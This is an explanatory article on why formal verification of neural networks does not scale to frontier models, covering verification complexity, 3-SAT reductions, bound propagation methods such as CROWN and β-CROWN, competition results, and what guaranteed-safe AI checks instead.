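# Why formal verification of neural networks does not scale to frontier models, and what guaranteed-safe AI verifies instead

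## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long proved such properties of ordinary software and chip designs. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have extended these methods to small neural networks, often for uses like aircraft collision avoidance, where one overlooked case could kill people. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are thousands of times larger, and the methods have not scaled to them. Partly for this reason, a family of proposals called guaranteed-safe AI mostly applies proofs to a system's outputs, checking them against a mathematical model of the world, rather than to the network itself.

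### Layers, weights and ReLUs

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. It consists of layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function. The layer takes a list of numbers x, computes A·x + b, and applies the activation function to the result. Each number in the layer's output belongs to one neuron. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. A network's size usually means its number of parameters.

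The most important activation function in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is straight except for a kink at zero. Without kinks or curves in the activation functions, a stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, which would be easy to check.

Three ReLUs are enough to compute the larger of two numbers. Bollig's example is

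ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2),

which equals the maximum of x1 and x2 for every pair. Bollig then keeps the same layout and puts in less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. For the inputs 3 and 2 the new network returns 3.049, for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, and for 4 and 93 it returns 92.79. Anyone who stopped there might conclude that it still computes the maximum, give or take a couple of per cent. It doesn't. For −3 and −2 all three ReLUs return zero, only the final bias is left, and the output is 0.07 where the maximum is −2. Three good results on positive numbers had left the negative ones entirely open.

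### The verification problem

A test runs the network on one input, whereas a proof has to cover all of them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in its standard form. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a property φ of the outputs, decide whether

for all x in X, φ(f(x)) holds.

A counterexample is an input in X for which the property fails. One counterexample refutes the property, so verifiers usually search for one, and they prove the property by showing that none can exist. Failing to find a counterexample, however long the search, does not prove the property. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an equivalent version of the problem, which specifies a set of forbidden outputs and requires that no permitted input produce any of them.

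Testing every input is impractical, even when the inputs are only slight variations of one small photograph. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for verification tools that uses small colour photographs, each consisting of 3,072 brightness values. Each value can move up or down by 1/255 of the full range, which is one step on the scale that image files use. Each value then has up to three possible settings, so a single photograph can have as many as 3^3072 variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Verifiers generally treat the inputs as real numbers rather than as steps on a scale, which makes the set of variants infinite.

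A specification is the property to be proved, written in a formal language. The most widely studied one is local robustness, which means that a classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. In the photograph task, the given input is one photograph and the distance is 1/255. A proof therefore covers only that photograph and images within that distance of it, and the next photograph needs its own proof.

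Local robustness is popular partly because the property people really want is too hard to specify. Bollig points out that a formal statement of when a picture shows a dog would be incredibly hard to write, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Other useful properties are easier to state formally. A lender might want a proof that a network's loan decision never changes when only the applicant's gender changes. An engineer might want a proof that a small network gives the same answers as a large one on some set of inputs, so that the small one can safely replace it. For controllers with very few inputs, the set X can even include every state under consideration. The networks in one VNN-COMP benchmark of this kind have two to six inputs each.

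### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated". Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Many practical tools are sound and incomplete. They compute bounds on the network's outputs and return "proved" if those bounds are tight enough to establish the property. Otherwise they return "unknown", and the property may still be true. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes this as the usual tradeoff for handling large networks. Complete verification of ReLU networks is possible in principle. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any specification that combines linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs, though not necessarily quickly.

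Some tools are unsound, and some of their developers acknowledge it. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, samples a network's outputs, searches around the highest and lowest for more extreme ones, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found satisfies the specification, even though the true range may be wider. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", a description that also fits careful testing in general.

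Because soundness matters so much, the competition's scoring penalizes errors heavily. A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Even so, Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen tools with at least one result on the main track that was incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such results, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one. An algorithm can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs. Many verification algorithms also reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them, so the function in the proof and the program in use can differ very close to the boundary of a property.

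### A small network to work with

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. Its one hidden layer has two ReLUs, and the output adds them up:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

All the weights are 1 or −1 and all the biases are zero. The question is whether y ever exceeds 2.5.

Here, X is the square of all pairs (x1, x2) with both numbers between −1 and 1, the specification is y ≤ 2.5, and a counterexample would be a pair in the square for which y is above 2.5. Testing the pair (0, 0) gives y = 0, (0.5, −0.5) gives y = 1, and (1, 1) gives y = 2. All three results satisfy the specification, but the square contains infinitely many other points, and Bollig's second network shows why three tests are not enough to trust the network on the rest.

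### Two other things called "verification"

Writers on AI also use the word "verification" for two quite different activities, and it is easy to mistake progress in one for progress in another.

One meaning is cryptographic. Suppose a company pays a cloud provider to run a large language model. The company sees only the text that comes back, so it cannot directly tell whether the provider ran the model it promised or a cheaper one. The provider can settle this with a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that a stated computation gave a stated result. The company can check the proof without seeing everything that went into the computation. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's whole response, where earlier work had covered a single token (a word or fragment of a word) or isolated components of the model. It handles two fairly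 small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and produces proofs at about 174 and 86 tokens per minute respectively. Using several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

This kind of proof shows that the promised model f produced the output y0 = f(x0) for one particular input x0. It doesn't cover any other input or put any condition on y0, so it would still be valid if y0 were a recipe for poison.

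The other activity is checking what a model has written. A model may produce a computer program, or a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A separate checker then confirms that the program meets its specification or that the proof is valid. This result concerns only the output, so it holds whatever the model's weights are and does not guarantee anything about what the model will write later. Guaranteed-safe AI relies heavily on this kind of checking, but the outputs it has to check include actions in the world.

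An entry in VNN-COMP 2026 shows how the senses of verification can be confused. A team at Stony Brook University built a verifier called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second, and Ladner and colleagues credit it with settling 3,108 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. It is not among the eight tools with faulty results. Vibecheck formally verifies other people's networks, but a model wrote Vibecheck's own code, and a clean competition record is evidence from testing, not a proof that the code is sound. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require verifiers to output a proof with each "proved" result, so others could check the proof as well as the tool's record.

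Only a proof about the network itself, over a whole set of inputs, is formal neural-network verification.

### The gap in size

The networks in the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and in most of the benchmarks every network has fewer than 10 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier, which the organisers include to push the tools towards larger networks. Tools may attempt the 18 problems posed about VGG-16, but its inclusion does not mean that any tool has proved them.

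Language models with public weights have now passed a trillion parameters. The French company Mistral lists its Large 4 model as open-weight. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to the technical documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). That is about 7,600 times the size of VGG-16. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its weights have been public since July 2026. Kimi K3 is about 20,000 times the size of VGG-16.

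Both models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token. Large 4 uses 49 billion per token and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, which are still about 350 and 750 times as many parameters as VGG-16 has. A proof over a set of inputs also could not simply ignore the remaining parameters, because different inputs may be processed by different experts.

For most closed frontier models even this rough comparison is impossible, since their developers do not publish how many parameters they have.

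## Why does exact verification become exponentially hard?

Testing three points of the small network left open whether y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ever exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A short calculation settles it. Call a ReLU on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once both states are known, no kinks remain and y is a linear formula. Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, and each pattern holds in its own part of the square:

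| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Where it holds | y equals | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four parts cover the whole square, so the maximum of y is 2 and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. The method is both sound and complete. If the specification had been y ≤ 1.9, the table would have provided the counterexample (1, 1).

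Each row is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Verification becomes hard because each extra ReLU can double the number of rows, so ten ReLUs give up to 1,024 rows and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90.

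Only unstable neurons add rows. A neuron is unstable if its ReLU's input can be either positive or negative within the set under verification. If x1 could only lie between 0.5 and 1, and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both ReLUs would always be on and one row would be enough. In general, n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n patterns. A network with no ReLUs needs only one row, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) confirms that verifying such a network is a linear programming problem.

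### How solvers search the patterns

Practical tools try to avoid writing out the table. One approach is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unstable ReLU with a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, its output v must satisfy

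v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a is 0, the first and third conditions force v to be zero, and the second then allows only z ≤ 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force v to equal z, and the first allows only z ≥ 0. The switch therefore reproduces the ReLU exactly. In the small network both limits are easy to find (l = −2 and u = 2), and two switches represent the four rows. A general-purpose optimiser searches for an input that violates the specification. It first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program. If this looser problem has no solution, the optimiser can discard every pattern at once. Otherwise it fixes a switch at 0 or 1 and solves the problem again.

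The other approach uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. A standard SMT solver splits each ReLU into an on case and an off case, so with n ReLUs it may have to check all 2^n combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays this splitting by extending simplex, a standard method for solving linear programs. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs one violated constraint at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

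One example in the Reluplex paper is a network with two ReLUs whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1. Reluplex has to determine whether any input in that range gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at zero, which is too low for the output, so it raises the output to 0.5. One ReLU now has an output of 0.5 and an input of zero. Reluplex raises that input to 0.5 as well, adjusts the network's input to match, and corrects the other ReLU's input. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a suitable input without having to consider any ReLU's active and inactive cases separately.

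Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. One property concerns an intruding aircraft that is far away and much slower than the drone: the network's score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a set threshold (low scores are good). Reluplex proved this for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about four and a half days in total and 1.5 million splits, or roughly 37,000 per network. That is slow, but it is nowhere near 2^300. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the state of all the others. (The implementation used floating-point arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that it was strictly sound.)

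Reluplex solved each of eight simpler test problems in at most 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and timed out after four hours on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split cases. Tjeng and colleagues later built a mixed-integer programming verifier that used tighter limits l and u. It was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that makes a classifier mislabel it.

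### From a logic puzzle to a network

Such gains are large, but probably no algorithm avoids exponential growth in every case, because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

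Katz and colleagues published the first proof that verification is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof, though they did not doubt the result.

The easier half is showing that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence, since anyone can run the network on it. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no argument that some counterexample can be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern, which can be checked by solving one linear program. By a standard theorem, if that linear program has a solution, it has one with few enough digits, which also fills the gap in the original argument.

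The other half shows that verification is at least as hard as a famous logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange's example has four variables and three clauses:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

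The translation into a network goes as follows.

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not X" becomes 1 − x.
2. Each clause becomes one ReLU. If the three terms of the clause have the values p, q and r, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). When all three are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the clause gets the value 0. When at least one is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the clause gets the value 1.
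3. The output adds up the clauses. In the example, it reaches 3 only if all three clauses are true.
4. Two more ReLUs per input force that input to be 0 or 1.

Without the last step the translation would be useless. If every input is ½, then p, q and r are all ½, their sum is 1.5, and every clause gets the value 1 whatever the formula is. Nor can the input set X rule this out, because linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between. So the network has to do the job itself, by computing

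ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

for each input. This equals −x below ½ and x − 1 above it, so it is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The specification asks for all of these values to be zero and for the sum of the clauses to equal their number. An input that achieves both exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

The flaw in the original proof was in this step. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues intended the function ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for some small ε, to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1. At x = ½ both ReLUs return zero, so the function accepts ½ too, and setting every input to ½ makes every formula look satisfiable. Katz and colleagues later repaired this step in a different way.

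Since the network is only a constant factor larger than the formula, a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

A counterexample is short evidence that a property fails, but a property that holds may have no short evidence. Deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete, and most complexity theorists believe that such problems do not always have short evidence for a "yes" answer. If they are right, some true properties of networks have no proof certificate (evidence that a small, trusted program can check) of reasonable length, so no verifier could produce one.

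### How simple can a hard network be?

One hidden layer is already enough. Sälzer and Lange merge the steps above into a single formula, with every input limited to the range from 0 to 1:

y = Σ [ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

The first sum, over the n inputs, is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum, over the clauses, is never negative, and for such inputs it is zero only when every clause is true. So y can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

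For the example formula, this gives a network with four inputs and 11 ReLUs, and the question is whether y can reach 2. It can, because setting X0 to true and the other variables to false gives y = 2. Setting every input to 0 gives y = 1 because the first clause fails, and setting every input to ½ gives y = 0. Proving that y stays below n/2 means proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks consists of networks that encode SAT problems.

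Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is hard even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and one output to any output threshold and to any input set, however small, that is defined by linear inequalities and is not completely flat.

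Having few inputs makes exact verification easier, up to a point. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between on and off along a straight line. With 300 ReLUs, these lines cut the plane into at most 45,151 pieces, so nearly all of the 2^300 on/off patterns never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general limit. With d inputs and h hidden layers of up to n ReLUs each, the number of pieces grows at most like n^(h·d). For fixed d and h, this is polynomial in n, and a verifier can check every piece.

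A polynomial running time can still be impractical. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so n^(h·d) is 50^30, or about 10^51. Froese and colleagues also prove that this kind of enumeration is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

Depth, as well as the number of inputs, can make verification hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) showed that verification is NP-complete on convex input sets such as boxes, even for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. Four inputs can encode a large logic problem because a single real number can have any number of digits. The construction stores a string of bits as a base-4 number, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each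 1 as the digit 3. A deep, narrow network then reads the number digit by digit.

Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid numbers, which a ReLU network needs because its output cannot jump. But a box also contains the invalid numbers in those gaps, so the fourth neuron records any forbidden digit, and the specification rejects inputs that trigger it. This check does the same job as step 4 in the 3-SAT translation. Verification takes polynomial time for networks with one neuron per layer, but whether it does for networks with two is an open question.

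Computing an approximate answer is hard too. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum output within any factor, however large, is NP-hard. Even an estimate within a factor of a million would reveal whether the output ever rises above zero, which is itself NP-hard to decide. Bournez and colleagues prove a similar result for absolute error. For width-4 networks with outputs between 0 and 1, estimating the worst-case output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard. So if P ≠ NP, a verifier that always finishes quickly and is never wrong must sometimes return "unknown", and its bounds must be very loose on some networks.

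### Rounding, smooth functions and transformers

All of this assumes exact arithmetic and ReLUs. Real systems differ in both respects, and mostly the problem gets harder.

Quantised networks store their numbers in a few bits, so every calculation involves rounding. Fixing the on/off pattern no longer reduces verification to a linear program, because rounding adds its own cases. Verifying quantised networks against bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits, is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP.

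For networks that use smooth curves such as the sigmoid or tanh instead of ReLUs, it is not even clear that an exact verification algorithm exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this question is equivalent to one Tarski posed in the 1950s, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The difficulty comes from requiring exact answers. With a small error tolerance, the problem is NP-complete again.

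Language models are transformers, a type of network that relates every token of a text to the others. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders, which read a text and return a single answer, and asked how hard it is to decide whether any text makes the encoder return 1. The difficulty depends on the precision of the arithmetic and the length of the text. If texts can be arbitrarily long and the arithmetic is exact, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can get every case right, however long it runs. It remains undecidable even if the number of bits used to store each value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

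Deployed models do arithmetic with a fixed number of bits and have a maximum text length, and either restriction makes the problem decidable. With a maximum length, the problem is NP-complete if its size is taken to grow in proportion to that length. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the maximum is written in binary, because the texts can then be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. A 20-digit binary number, for example, can allow a million tokens. With a fixed number of bits and no maximum length, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, at least if the encoder can use any representation of token positions. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

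Running the same network repeatedly, as a controller does at every time step, has a similar effect. Bournez and colleagues show that deciding whether a repeated width-4 network ever reaches a forbidden state is NP-complete when the problem's size grows in proportion to the maximum number of repetitions. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete when that maximum is written in digits, and undecidable when there is no maximum.

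The weights may also be uncertain, for instance because an attacker could alter them. Some questions about what a network could do with altered weights are at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves this even for networks without ReLUs.

### Why solvers often succeed anyway

For ReLU networks, the hardness results rule out fast exact algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which was unproved as of early December 2026. A more practical objection is that the results concern the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to verify, but the examples were constructed by encoding logic problems in the weights rather than by training.

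Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that small random changes to a network's weights and biases do not always make exact verification easy, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas that either can be satisfied completely or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard. For a formula with m clauses, the resulting network's maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3·m in the second. This gap grows with the formula, so random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight and bias is very unlikely to close it. Under the same assumption, therefore, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian notes that this does not show that typical trained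 networks are hard to verify.

For trained networks, the best evidence comes from running verifiers on them. Tjeng and colleagues measured how long exact verification took for classifiers of handwritten digits, when the brightness of each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range. The figures are averages per image:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
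| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

Adversarial training shows the network images that an attacker has altered. Certified training goes further and minimises a provable bound on the network's worst-case error. Total size is a poor guide to verification time here. The slowest network to verify has only 500 ReLUs, while one with nearly a hundred times as many took a seventh of the time. The two small convolutional networks differ only in their training, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The number of possibly unstable neurons is a better guide, though not a perfect one. Verification is also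 faster when the verifier can quickly rule out most of the wrong answers.

The solver rarely needs a full search, even over the unstable neurons. The small convolutional network with certified training has 121 of them on average, which allows up to 2^121 patterns. The solver examined an average of 1.9 cases per image, and for at least half of the images it examined none, because the limits on each ReLU's input were enough to determine the result. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced those limits with cruder, symmetric ones, the average rose to 1,279 cases and the time rose from 3.5 seconds to over an hour.

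These conditions are favourable because the networks are small, each proof covers only slight variations of one image, and three of the five networks were trained with methods meant to make such proofs easier. Tjeng and colleagues' largest network, with 107,496 ReLUs, classifies small colour photographs, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of them. But that network, which also had certified training, misclassified 73% of unaltered test photographs. The ACAS Xu properties cover much larger parts of the input space, and Reluplex could take hours to check them on networks with only 300 ReLUs.

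A verifier can treat a ReLU as stable only if it can prove that the ReLU's input never changes sign. The size of the remaining exponential search therefore depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the values inside the network.

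## How do faster methods bound a network's outputs, and where do they lose precision?

Bound propagation computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron, layer by layer, without trying any on/off patterns. The limits are sound, meaning the true value always lies between them, but they can be too wide to show whether a property holds. The small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows how the main methods differ. Its true maximum is 2, and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

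### Interval propagation

The simplest method carries one interval per neuron through the network. For a layer that computes z = W·x + b, the largest possible z combines each positive weight with the upper limit of its input and each negative weight with the lower limit. The smallest z does the reverse:

upper limit of z = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b

lower limit of z = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b

Here W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. On the small network this gives:

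1. x1 + x2 is at most 1 + 1 = 2 and at least −1 − 1 = −2.
2. x1 − x2 is at most 1 − (−1) = 2 and at least −1 − 1 = −2.
3. Each ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2].
4. The output adds two numbers between 0 and 2, so it lies in [0, 4].

The bound y ≤ 4 does not prove y ≤ 2.5, so the answer is "unknown". For y to reach 4, both ReLU inputs would have to equal 2 at once, which requires x2 to be both 1 and −1. The method misses this because, after the first layer, it stores only a separate range for each input and not their shared dependence on x2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the same first layer to show that this imprecision occurs even without the ReLUs. The output would then be 2·x1, which ranges from −2 to 2, but interval propagation gives −4 to 4.

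### CROWN

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It encloses every unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. A stable ReLU needs no enclosure, since it equals either 0 or z. CROWN then starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons with positive coefficients and the lower line for those with negative coefficients. CROWN replaces each input by its worst value only at the end.

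In the small network l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x2 cancels out, as it should. The bound is tighter but still above 2.5, so the answer remains "unknown". The remaining error comes from the lines. At (1, 0) each ReLU returns 1, but its upper line allows 1.5.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example network with two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. Its true output ranges from −33 to 18.9. CROWN bounds the output between −42 and 24.3, and interval propagation bounds it between −56 and 32.

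The extra precision takes more time to compute. CROWN needs limits for every hidden layer before it can draw the lines, and each layer's limits require a separate backward pass. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

### What α-CROWN optimises

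The upper line of an unstable ReLU is fixed once l and u are known, but any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN picks the slope by a rule of thumb, while α-CROWN improves it by gradient descent. When computing a lower bound on the output, α-CROWN searches for the slopes that make that bound as high as possible.

The lower bound of the small network shows the effect. With slope α for both ReLUs,

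y ≥ α·(x1 + x2) + α·(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

A slope of 1 gives y ≥ −2, a slope of ½ gives y ≥ −1, and a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. All three bounds are sound, so the optimiser can stop at any time and still have a valid one.

Optimising the slopes leaves the upper bound at 3, so optimisation alone cannot prove y ≤ 2.5. As LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, the slopes affect an upper bound only through neurons with negative coefficients, and both coefficients here are positive.

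### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an unstable ReLU into its on and off cases and bounds each case separately. Within each case the split ReLU is linear, so it needs no enclosing lines. If the bound for a case is still too loose, the method splits that case again.

1. First ReLU off: it returns 0, so y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2. This is below 2.5, and the case is finished.
2. First ReLU on: it equals x1 + x2, so y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This case needs another split.
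3. First ReLU on, second on: y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
4. First ReLU on, second off: y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

No finished case allows more than 2, and the point (1, 1) reaches 2, so the maximum is 2 and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. The search finished three cases, compared with four rows in the full table of patterns. A split doesn't always lower the bound immediately. In step 2 the bound is still 3, as it was before any splitting.

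Branch and bound is complete because once every unstable ReLU in a case is fixed, the case is a linear program, which can be solved exactly. For networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu controllers, verifiers often split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs.

### What β-CROWN adds

The calculation above maximised each formula over the whole square, although each case covers only part of it. This did not affect the check of y ≤ 2.5, but it can make a split almost useless for other questions.

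Suppose the question is whether y can be negative. With both ReLUs on, y = 2·x1, and the minimum over the whole square is −2. But both ReLUs are on only where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. β-CROWN builds these conditions into the bound by subtracting multiples of them:

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2), with β1 and β2 at least 0.

At every point in this case, the subtracted terms are zero or positive, so the right-hand side is still a valid lower bound. With β1 = β2 = 1, the bound is 0 everywhere, which proves y ≥ 0 for this case. β-CROWN uses gradient descent to find good values of β and the slopes α together.

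Earlier verifiers typically solved a linear program for each case. β-CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, so it runs well on GPUs (graphics processors, which carry out many identical calculations in parallel). The cases share the same network weights and differ only in their splits and their values of α and β. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the software behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of open cases in a single pass. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines all these methods, won that year's competition.

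### Making the search smaller

Two recent additions to α,β-CROWN reuse information that ordinary branch and bound discards. The first is BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. BICCOS adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that tighten a relaxation without excluding any real counterexample. For example, if the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that leave ReLUs 1 and 3 both off, any counterexample must turn on at least one of them. BICCOS can therefore add the inequality a1 + a3 ≥ 1 to every open case, where a1 and a3 are 1 when the corresponding ReLU is on and 0 when it is off.

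Many such inequalities are useless at first, because the other branches of the search already have one of the two ReLUs on. BICCOS therefore checks whether the proof still works with fewer splits, since a shorter inequality rules out more. On a benchmark of 200 image-classification problems, at most 168 of which are provable, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 125.

The second addition, from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, removes parts of the input set that cannot contain a counterexample. The small network shows how well this can work. CROWN gave y ≤ x1 + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only if x1 is above 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. In the remaining part both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line becomes 0.8·z + 0.4. CROWN now gives

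y ≤ 0.8·(x1 + x2) + 0.4 + 0.8·(x1 − x2) + 0.4 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which proves the property without splitting a single ReLU.

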